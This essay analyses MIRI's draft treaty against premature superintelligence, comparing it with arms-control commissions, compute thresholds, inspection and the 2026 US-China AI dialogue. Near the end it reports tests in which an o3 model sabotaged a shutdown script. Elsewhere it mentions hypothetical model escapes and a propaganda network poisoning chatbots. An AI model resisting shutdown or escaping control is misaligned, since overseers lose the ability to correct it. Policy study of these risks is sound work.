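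The full text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think AI companies are on course to build something nobody can control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. It is meant to stop anyone from creating artificial superintelligence (ASI) until it is safe, which the drafters think could take decades. They accept that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and they describe many of their numbers as guesses. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also call themselves "not well-versed in international law".

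### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

Under Article I, the parties promise not to build ASI and not to allow work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines ASI as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build ASI. The limits themselves are numbers:

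| Limit | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans new training above this amount |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Bans further training of an existing model above this amount |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Requires a report and approval before training starts |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100s, or equivalent | Chips must be in a declared and monitored facility |

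The drafters calculate that 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

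Articles IV to VII explain how the parties would check compliance. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP must submit its code and data in advance and may use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then give written approval at the site, and either can refuse, even if the site is in a third country. Each party has 120 days to move its larger chip clusters into declared facilities and register them, and must update the register at least every 90 days. Monitors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If the monitoring body can't tell whether chips are doing something prohibited, the operator must switch them off.

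Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not join as a party. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### A council with two members

Article III creates a coalition of all the parties, with two organs. The Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections. Its first members are the United States and China, which also pay the regular budget. The drafters expect the council might expand. It decides by consensus, so nothing changes if its members can't agree. They may invite other parties to join the debate, but those parties have no vote.

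The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work of tracking chips, monitoring their use and classifying research. A Director-General runs it for a four-year term, renewable once. The Council appoints and can recall the Director-General, and each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

The commentary compares the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that Board decides by vote. The Council would consist of two rivals and act only by agreement, which makes it much closer to the ABM Treaty's commission. However, the American and Soviet commissioners made rules only for their own countries, while the Council would make rules for every party.

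The website version calls its organisation the ISIA. *Article III* of that version explains that the treaty has to create this body because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which was already more than a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the task of inspections.

### Changing a limit

The limits could not stay fixed for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what had once needed 9 × 10²⁴, and the technical body would have to lower the ban from 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to hold abilities steady. Progress can also come in jumps. The same research estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly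 two years of ordinary progress.

The Director-General normally proposes changes to the technical rules. But if waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change a training limit, the size of a covered chip cluster or the boundary of restricted research. The change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Suppose researchers discover a training method that halves the computation needed. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the new limit binds every party at once. The limit returns to 10²⁴ on 31 March unless the United States and China have both approved the change. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, no single party can make an adjustment lapse by withholding approval.

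The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. Article III lets the technical body "propose" them, while Article IV lets it "modify" the training limits under the Article III procedure. The draft does not specify whether a change takes effect if neither Council member responds, or how long they have to veto it. It also does not prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same emergency change on the thirty-first day. Negotiators would have to fix these points, because a government that wanted to delay a stricter limit could exploit them.

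### Redefining restricted research

Article VIII restricts research as well as training, because better methods could make the computing limits useless. It covers:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI;
- ways of spreading training across many small sites;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient chips.

Research on a specific application, such as diagnosing disease, is unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities. The technical body's Research Controls division sorts restricted work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they must stop. Every party sends a representative to this division, but the draft sets no voting rule for it.

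The division may interpret these categories, answer questions from researchers, and revise the definitions when circumstances change. In the other treaties, an agreed interpretation and an adjustment usually follow separate procedures, but here one office could do both in a single reply. Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a cheaper way to train a model that reads X-rays, and the method would work as well for a chatbot. The division could tell the laboratory that the definition already covers its method, or it could widen the definition. Either way, the laboratory would have to stop or accept monitoring, and Article IX requires its government to punish violations.

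The draft's main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear weapons information secret by default and let a commission decide what to release. But that commission applied one country's law, and Congress could overrule it. The draft also mistakenly omits Article VIII from the lists, in Articles III and XIV, of articles whose technical details the technical body may change. Only the emergency clause and Article VIII itself confirm the power to redefine research.

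### Inspections, disputes and the use of force

Articles X and XI follow the Chemical Weapons Convention more closely than any other part of the draft. The commentary traces the dispute procedure to the Convention's Articles IX, XII and XIV, and the challenge inspections to its own inspection rules. It also cites the Convention as a precedent for the withdrawal clause. But the drafters changed most of what they borrowed:

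| Subject | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a government to explain | 10 days to answer | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify |
| Starting a challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members vote to stop it | Needs consensus in the Executive Council |
| Access to the site | At least 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours at the perimeter | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
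| Number of inspections | No fixed limit | At most 20 a year in each country |
| Unsettled disputes | Council may help; ICJ if both sides agree | Council may help; no court |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up or disables its larger chip clusters |

The second row matters most, because under the draft the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

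A dispute begins when one party raises a concern with another about a suspected violation or an "ambiguous" situation, wording similar to what American and Soviet negotiators chose in 1972. The other party has five days to answer. The drafters halved the Convention's ten-day deadline because AI changes quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. If the answer does not settle the matter, the first party can ask the Executive Council for help. The Council may share what it knows, have the technical body gather documents and hold closed technical sessions, or consider a challenge inspection. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. The text does not exclude the accused country from the decision, so a finding against either founding member would apparently need that member's agreement.

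Article XI does not refer to any court. The commentary on it says parties are "encouraged" to take cases to the ICJ, but this apparently describes what the Chemical Weapons Convention provides. The commentary also suggests that the Council could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, which is not in the article either.

Article XII helps explain the short deadlines. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build ASI, any party may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The draft calls these a last resort and requires the attacker to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. The Council does not have to approve an action beforehand, but it reviews each one afterwards. The drafters hope the dispute procedure is fast enough that governments will wait for its result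 before attacking, a pressure that none of the commissions in the older treaties faced.

### Reviews, revision and withdrawal

Article XIII lets the technical body run its own tests on models that developers have trained within the limits, to see what a given amount of computation now achieves and whether the limits need to change. The ozone treaty's expert panels do a similar job. Governments may receive a summary of the results, and the Director-General can release details to them or to the public if that might reduce the risk of human extinction.

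Article XIV distinguishes technical changes from amendments to the main articles. The Council circulates a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree on it. Other parties can only recommend amendments, though all parties may attend a review conference every three years. The draft does not provide for ratification of amendments, so Washington and Beijing could change the treaty for everyone. The Vienna Convention permits this if the treaty says so, but many governments would hesitate to give up their right to consent to future duties. The US Senate would probably object too, because it has insisted on a say in new interpretations of arms treaties.

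The agreement has no end date. Article XV lets a party leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the ground the United States used to leave the ABM Treaty. During its year of notice, the departing country must remove or destroy its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. It also remains open to attack under Article XII if it later tries to build ASI.

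### Designs that rely more on independent judgment

The MIRI draft leaves almost every important decision to two governments. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, considers giving some of that power to a tribunal. It mainly proposes that governments build their AI agents to obey instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. For instance, two countries could agree that their agents will never attack each other's power grids, and neither would then need to watch every order the other gives.

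Such agents would have to interpret the treaty constantly, and under the ordinary rules they would need to take the parties' later agreements into account. If the two governments agreed that "self-replication" includes copying a model to a rented server, every agent would need to know within a day. That would require retraining the agents often or connecting them to an official database. The agents' reliance on later agreements also gives governments a reason to falsify the record. The article cites the Pravda network, a group of websites that has published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. Agents could avoid much of this risk by relying only on authenticated documents.

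A harder problem arises when a clause has several defensible readings. Each government would want its agents to choose the reading that suits it, as its human lawyers already do. Different governments' agents could then follow the same treaty and behave quite differently.

The article therefore suggests naming an authoritative interpreter, such as a special tribunal or arbitral body. It could rule on actual incidents and also on hypothetical cases, so that agents have guidance before a real case arises. If the agents worked as intended, they would apply its rulings directly, whereas the courts described so far depend on the losing government choosing to comply. But according to the article, today's agents are too unreliable for this, and governments would still need a way to check that the other side's agents follow the treaty.

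The article offers the UN tribunal on the law of the sea, the International Whaling Commission, and the WTO's panels and Appellate Body as precedents. The whaling commission is an odd choice because it cannot issue binding interpretations. The WTO is a better comparison, partly because it also illustrates the danger, raised in the article, that governments may abandon a treaty if a tribunal moves too far from what they intended.

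Other proposals divide the work among several bodies. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sort AI systems by risk in the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, while riskier ones would need licences based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop the most dangerous ones until adequate safeguards existed. A council would take the main political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. Disputes would go to a separate adjudication mechanism, so the governments on the council would not have to judge each other.

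*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a "conditional" AI safety treaty. A note to their post *New AI safety treaty paper out* gives an example of a numerical safety goal from nuclear power, the American regulator's target for how rarely a reactor core should suffer damage. An independent body could apply a number like that more easily than a phrase such as "materially advance toward ASI". Such a number would be hard to calculate for AI because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before developers train it.

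The campaign group ControlAI puts more emphasis on timing. Its plan *A Narrow Path* begins with measures meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It then proposes international institutions to keep those measures in place despite rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers.

Inspectors could also be more independent than under MIRI's proposal. If an AI treaty triggered some inspections automatically, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose, neither Washington nor Beijing would have to approve them.

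### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The agreement the two governments reached is much more modest. It came out of trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, just before President Xi Jinping's visit to President Donald Trump. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the negotiators had discussed AI.

The White House published the results late on 25 September. According to its fact sheet, as described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two countries would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. They would also set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

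The Chinese accounts agree on the main points. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's Foreign Ministry included the dialogue and the channel in an eight-point consensus from the summit. The Ministry of Commerce said in a statement, carried by the state newspaper Global Times in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue, which falls under the two countries' existing mechanism for trade talks. The ministry also said that He and Bessent held the first session in September, although some reports described the November meeting as the first.

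The governments also emphasised different things. On 28 September, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent named specific dangers, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government. In a New York speech on 10 November, he added that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

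A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the November round was still ahead. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, but neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It remains unconfirmed whether the two sides met before the end of the month.

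### How the dialogue compares with a treaty commission

The closest older body to the dialogue is the ABM Treaty's commission.

| | ABM Treaty commission | MIRI's proposed bodies | US–China dialogue, as announced by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A ratified treaty | A treaty nobody has signed | Statements by each government |
| People | A commissioner and deputy on each side, with staff | Executive Council and a permanent technical body | He and Bessent as leaders; channel staff not named |
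| Meetings | At least twice a year | No fixed schedule for the Council | A first session, and a second due in November |
| Rules to interpret | Limits on missile defences | Limits on training, chips and research | None |
| Power to change rules | Procedures | Nearly everything, by consensus | None announced |
| Duty to answer questions | No deadline | 5 days | None announced |
| Source of facts | Each side's own intelligence | Inspectors, monitored chips and intelligence | Whatever each side chooses to report, plus its own intelligence |

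The dialogue is not a standing commission in the sense used here, because it has no treaty to apply. If one government concealed an incident, the other could complain but could not cite a rule that required a warning. It is too early to conclude much from the lack of procedures two months after a summit, since the ABM Treaty's commission took about a year to get its detailed regulations.

The channel would need a definition of "incident" before either government could rely on it. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. A model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers might count, or the governments might save the channel for attacks on a power grid. If each side decides for itself what counts, neither can safely assume from the other's silence that nothing has happened.

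The US and China also have not fully agreed on what to call the technology. According to the White House, both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and its own statements still refer to artificial intelligence. The difference is harmless in a summit communiqué but would matter in a treaty, because the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while the MIRI draft uses almost the same word only for a machine that could destroy humanity.

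Putting the dialogue under the trade talks places it with Bessent and He, who meet regularly and have their presidents' attention, which the arms control commissioners often lacked. But if the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue could stop with them, much as New START's commission stopped meeting because of the war in Ukraine. Mint reported that the two sides had agreed to extend their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by only two months.

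The MIRI researchers expected something like this to come first. They sketch a six-stage path from a joint declaration and basic information-sharing to secure channels between senior officials, and only later to binding limits. In the second stage, the two governments would also tell each other about the largest training runs in advance and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most dangerous systems, including where the data centres are. The reported terms of the September agreement don't include advance notice of training runs or yearly reports.

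## Whether a standing commission could oversee advanced AI

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries ratified a treaty that capped the computation used to train AI, and set up a standing commission to run it. The older commissions did best with numbers, lists and procedures, and this cap would be a number. But it would go out of date much faster than any limit on CFCs or whaling, and most of the organisations it restricted would be private companies with secrets to protect.

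### How fast a limit would go out of date

The computation needed for a given ability falls each year, and most newer estimates of the rate are higher than the MIRI draft's factor of three. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The top figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measured how quickly later developers match an ability someone else has already reached. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10 times, with individual results from 2 to 400, and calls its own method quite unreliable. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is also about 10 times a year, and Ho gives an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

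The table applies Ho's figures to the delays of different procedures. An entry of 3.2 means that a developer who stays exactly at the old limit can now get results that would have taken 3.2 times as much computation when the parties set that limit.

| Procedure | Delay | At 2× a year | At 10× a year | At 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 30 days | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Twice-yearly session | 6 months | 1.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
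| Ozone-style adjustment | At least a year | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Contested change to a list, like the Novichok agents | 600 days | 3.1 | 44 | 620 |
| Long court case | 4 years | 16 | 10,000 | 6.25 million |

At the older estimate of threefold a year, the limit would loosen by a factor of 1.09 in 30 days, 1.7 in six months and 81 in four years. If the rate were 10 times a year, a commission that met twice a year could roughly keep up by cutting the limit by two-thirds at every session, which no court could do.

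Even a fast commission would eventually have to set the limit too low to enforce. At the tenfold yearly rate, a ban that began at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁰ after four years to have the same effect. A single H100 chip could do that much computation in about a day, and no inspectorate could watch every chip.

Progress under a treaty might be slower than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that many of the measured gains come from methods that save more computation in larger training runs, so the gains may reflect bigger runs more than new ideas. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, those gains would stop growing too. Restrictions on research should also slow progress. But AI now does some of the research itself. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,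 recently found AI abilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A commission would therefore need to measure progress regularly instead of relying on a forecast.

The European Union already has a procedure for changing a compute threshold. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must amend that number when technical progress makes this necessary. It does so through a delegated act, a rule made under powers given to it by the European Parliament and the member governments. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments, voting in the Council, object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. By Ho's best guess, the threshold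 would loosen by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six, and it would loosen further during drafting.

No single EU government can block a change to the threshold, which makes the procedure much stronger than a two-party commission. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable, so updating the threshold late does less harm. But the 27 governments had already accepted a common executive and court, and their threshold triggers duties instead of a ban. The United States and China would find it much harder to give an outside body that power over a ban.

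### Limiting the result instead of the computation

A treaty could avoid some of this by limiting how good a model is, however much computation went into it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores being better. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on the company's main test, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

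Such a limit would not loosen as algorithms improved, but the parties would have to agree, through the commission, on the test text and on how models divide text into pieces, because scores depend on both. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that Microsoft could publish a comparable score, 0.819, only because it had access to OpenAI's test and divided text the same way. He adds that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later and it was far more capable. Most of those gains came from later stages of training, which perplexity largely doesn't measure, so a treaty that relied on perplexity alone would not have prevented them.

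### Companies and their secrets

A treaty binds governments, and each government has to bind its companies through domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, with international inspectors visiting private chemical plants. Neither the United States nor China has decided who would do this for AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, knows the most about advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The security agencies have more authority but less experience testing models. China also lacks an evaluator with clear powers. A commissioner from either country might therefore agree to a rule that nobody at home could apply.

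For now, American AI companies mostly make promises about their own conduct. Six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by board members by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Audits could give a treaty commission useful records if the law required the audits and the auditors did not depend on the companies for their fees.

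Secrecy would limit what the commissioners could discuss. An American executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. But the benchmark that determines which models qualify is classified, because it could reveal what the government knows about cyberattacks. American delegates could hardly agree on a common threshold with China while keeping their own secret. Companies have secrets too. Anthropic gave METR deep access for METR's study of the pace of progress, but redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. A commission's inspectors would face the same problem unless the treaty specified what they could show to other governments.

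### Could inspectors check?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could probably verify many AI agreements, but only with strong political support and some participation by the monitored countries. Most of the technical methods they describe need years of development. One would check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to distant servers. Another would limit the data passing between groups of chips, so that each group could be used to answer users' questions but not easily as part of a large training run. Until such methods are ready, inspectors could do much of the verification by entering data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras.

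Counting chips does not show what they are doing, so a data centre could also keep a record of every job. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted, then check whether the unexplained computing time was enough for a forbidden run.

A commission should consult inspectors before lowering the limit on training runs, because each cut would make their job harder. A data centre with 1,000 H100 chips has 8.76 million chip-hours a year. By MIRI's figures, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 270,000 chip-hours, or 3 per cent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for 97 per cent of the centre's chip-hours to rule out one such run. If the commission lowered the limit tenfold the next year, they would have to account for 99.7 per cent. A developer could also make a run harder to detect by spreading it across several centres.

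### States outside the agreement

A commission cannot interpret a treaty for countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years. They expect the United States and China to bring in almost everyone else through security guarantees, access to permitted AI and, if necessary, sanctions.

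That is plausible while a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, because members could refuse to sell to outsiders. The ozone treaty's parties similarly restrict trade with countries that have not joined. But smugglers already evade existing chip controls, and Barnett warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. A commission could keep the list of countries that may buy chips, but it could do little about chips those countries already had.

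### Does reinforcement learning count as "training"?

A hypothetical dispute shows how the designs would differ. A treaty bans "training" a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, without defining training, but lets anyone run an existing model. A company in Southland builds a model using 8 × 10²³ FLOP, then begins three months of reinforcement learning. The model attempts millions of programming problems, software marks the answers, and the company adjusts the model to make successful answers more likely. The attempts will take another 8 × 10²³ FLOP and the adjustments 10²³.

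Southland counts the original training and the adjustments, for a legal total of 9 × 10²³. Northland also counts the attempts, bringing the total to 1.7 × 10²⁴, well over the limit. Both have a case, because attempting a problem is the same operation as answering a customer, which the treaty allows, but the company is generating these attempts only to improve the model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act would support Northland, because it includes all computation intended to improve a model before release, even computation used to generate training data. Disputes like this may become common, since Barnett expects that future developments might blur the line between training a model and running it.

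In a two-party commission, Northland raises the question at the next session, four months after the run began and a month after it ended. Southland explains in private what the company did. If both governments want a settlement, they sign a statement that future runs must count the attempts. The statement is an agreed interpretation, and neither government has to admit anything, as with the SA-5 radar. But Southland keeps the model. If Southland's companies are ahead in reinforcement learning, it may prefer to leave the word undefined, and Northland's companies will soon start similar runs.

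**A voting council with inspectors.** Northland complains in the first week. Inspectors visit the data centre, read its records and confirm the computation figures within a month, so the governments disagree only about what the word means. The council votes by more than two-thirds to count the attempts. Southland objects that this is an amendment it never agreed to. If the treaty lets the council adopt binding interpretations, Southland has to stop the run. It could instead shut out the inspectors, as Iran did, leaving the council with less information than before.

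**A court** would start from the ordinary meaning of "training" and the treaty's purpose. It would probably side with Northland, because a limit that leaves out nearly half the computation used to improve a model would be easy to avoid. Within weeks it could order the company to pause, but the final judgment might take four years. By then, at the tenfold rate, a developer could match the disputed model with a ten-thousandth of the computation. If Southland had accepted the court's jurisdiction, the ruling would still be useful because it would define training for everyone.

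None of these bodies could reverse a finished training run. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem, since ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and the best open models take up only about a terabyte. A country that makes too much CFC can make up for it by producing less the next year, but a trained model remains. A rough decision before the run may therefore be more useful than a careful one afterwards. The drafters could also have avoided much of the dispute with a default rule that disputed computation counts towards the limit until the commission decides otherwise, which would have required Southland to ask for a ruling before starting.

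### The accused party's veto

An AI commission that needed both sides' agreement could fail as the INF and New START commissions did when Russia was the accused.

The United States and China probably would not join a commission without a veto, but the treaty's drafters can still choose what happens while one side is blocking a decision. If the disputed activity has to stop until both governments agree, the accused government has a reason to settle. However, one government could complain about every promising training run in the other country, as India says Pakistan has done with Indian dams. The treaty could limit how many pauses each government may request in a year and end each pause after a few weeks unless independent inspectors find good grounds for the complaint.

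### Changes that escape legislatures

A tenfold cut in the treaty's main limit would go well beyond the technical changes that New START left to its commissioners. If commissioners could make such a cut, legislators might approve a ban on a handful of very large training runs and find three years later that it applied to university laboratories.

When legislatures ratify the treaty, they can approve a range for the compute limit instead of a single number. They might let the commission set the limit anywhere between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP and cut it by no more than two-thirds at a time, with anything further needing new ratification. The ozone treaty's parties gave similar consent in advance. An objection period like the EU's would add a check on individual changes but delay them by a few months. A new ban on a type of research should still go back to legislatures, because a range of numbers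 gives them little idea of what such a ban might cover.

### Capture by the leading states or firms

The United States and China would run the MIRI draft's council, and other countries might suspect them of protecting their lead. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, is a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not accept an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

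Companies might also shape the rules in their own favor. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that the signatories of the September accord promised only controls they already had. If Congress later made those controls compulsory, smaller competitors would have to pay for systems that the large companies had already built.

Even the MIRI draft's ban on the largest training runs, which would restrict the leading companies most, would preserve their lead. They could keep selling models that they had trained before the ban, some of them with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and no newcomer could legally use that much. Governments could respond by requiring the companies to offer access to these models on equal terms. In the commission, separate majorities for developing and developed countries, as in the ozone treaty, would give outsiders some protection, but the United States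 and China would probably resist this voting rule.

### The case against any AI treaty

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) rejects the whole idea of an AI treaty. It argues that China wants a treaty because the country is behind and intends to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg expect American courts to enforce the rules on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure that nobody in China obeys them. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing to inspect, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. They would rather deny China and its allies chips, software and expertise while the United States develops AI as fast as possible.

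Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors cannot tell what a model is for by looking at the hardware, but enforcing a compute limit only requires counting chips and the hours they run. Chips are physical objects that come from a few factories. The export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer rely on the same fact, because they would also require tracking chips around the world. Dodge and Hochberg list cases in which Chinese buyers got around existing controls, including a scheme in Singapore that allegedly hid where servers were going. These cases are evidence against export controls as much as against a treaty.

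Their argument about trust is stronger. The Soviet Union did violate the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the United States could see the radar from space, complain about it and keep its right to withdraw. A secret training run would be harder to detect and might be over in months, so an AI treaty would need far more intrusive inspections than the ABM Treaty had. If China refused them, the United States should not sign.

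The two writers also worry about the technology itself. They describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model, when not told to allow itself to be shut down, sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. They call finding some way to control the spread of advanced AI "incredibly important". Yet their policy restrains only America's adversaries, so it offers no protection if an American company loses control of its own model.

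### Talks without a treaty

Others want the two governments to cooperate but think a commission would be premature. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends regular meetings where technical experts would share methods for testing models and preventing misuse. Neither side would bargain or make its safety measures depend on the other's. The paper cites the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government held that view anyway, so neither had to trust the other to keep a promise.

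In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) propose bringing more scientists into unofficial talks, some of which officials also attend. The Asia Society expects a mix of expert channels, political supervision and small confidence-building measures to emerge over at least one or two years, starting with cybersecurity and biological weapons.

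Informal talks can start without a treaty, and they let American and Chinese engineers learn how the other side works before anyone has to negotiate a limit. The two countries' first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, shows why the choice of people matters. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, while Asia Society thinks that neither delegation came from institutions with enough technical capacity. On either account, a commission set up now would probably have trouble finding suitable members.

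But talks of this kind can't restrain a government that sees an advantage in going ahead. Both sides can agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons, but without a bargain they are less likely to agree that their own companies should give up a more powerful model. MacCarthy and Schonander would rule out even shared norms as a goal, which seems too cautious. The experts could agree on how to count the computation in a training run without limiting how much anyone uses, and a later treaty would then already have one of its hardest definitions.

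### Mixed designs

A treaty could combine a commission with automatic rules, inspectors and a court, and use each for what it does best.

Under the MIRI draft, emergency cuts to the limit expire after 30 days, so a government that wants a looser limit only has to wait. The parties could reverse this by having the limit fall every month unless they vote to stop it. A cut of about 17 per cent a month would match the estimated rate of tenfold a year. But if the true rate were twofold, the limit would be 25 times too strict after two years, and if it were fiftyfold, the limit would be 25 times too loose. The schedule would need correcting every few months, using tests of what developers could build within the limit.

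Provisional measures suit AI better than they suit dams. A developer can save a training run and resume it later, so a short pause mainly delays the work and leaves chips idle, whereas a finished model may be impossible to take back. The head of the inspectorate could order a pause of, say, two weeks, and the commission would decide whether to extend it. But a government can ignore such an order, as India's response to the Indus arbitrators shows. A pause would be more reliable if inspectors were already in the data centre and could see whether the chips had stopped.

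Independent fact-finding is probably the most valuable addition to a two-party commission. Inspectors should have a narrow task, such as reporting how much computation a run used and what the company did with it. The treaty should give their report some legal effect. For example, the commission might have to accept the figures unless both governments rejected them within ten days. Neither government could then reject the figures on its own, though each could still argue about what the treaty meant.

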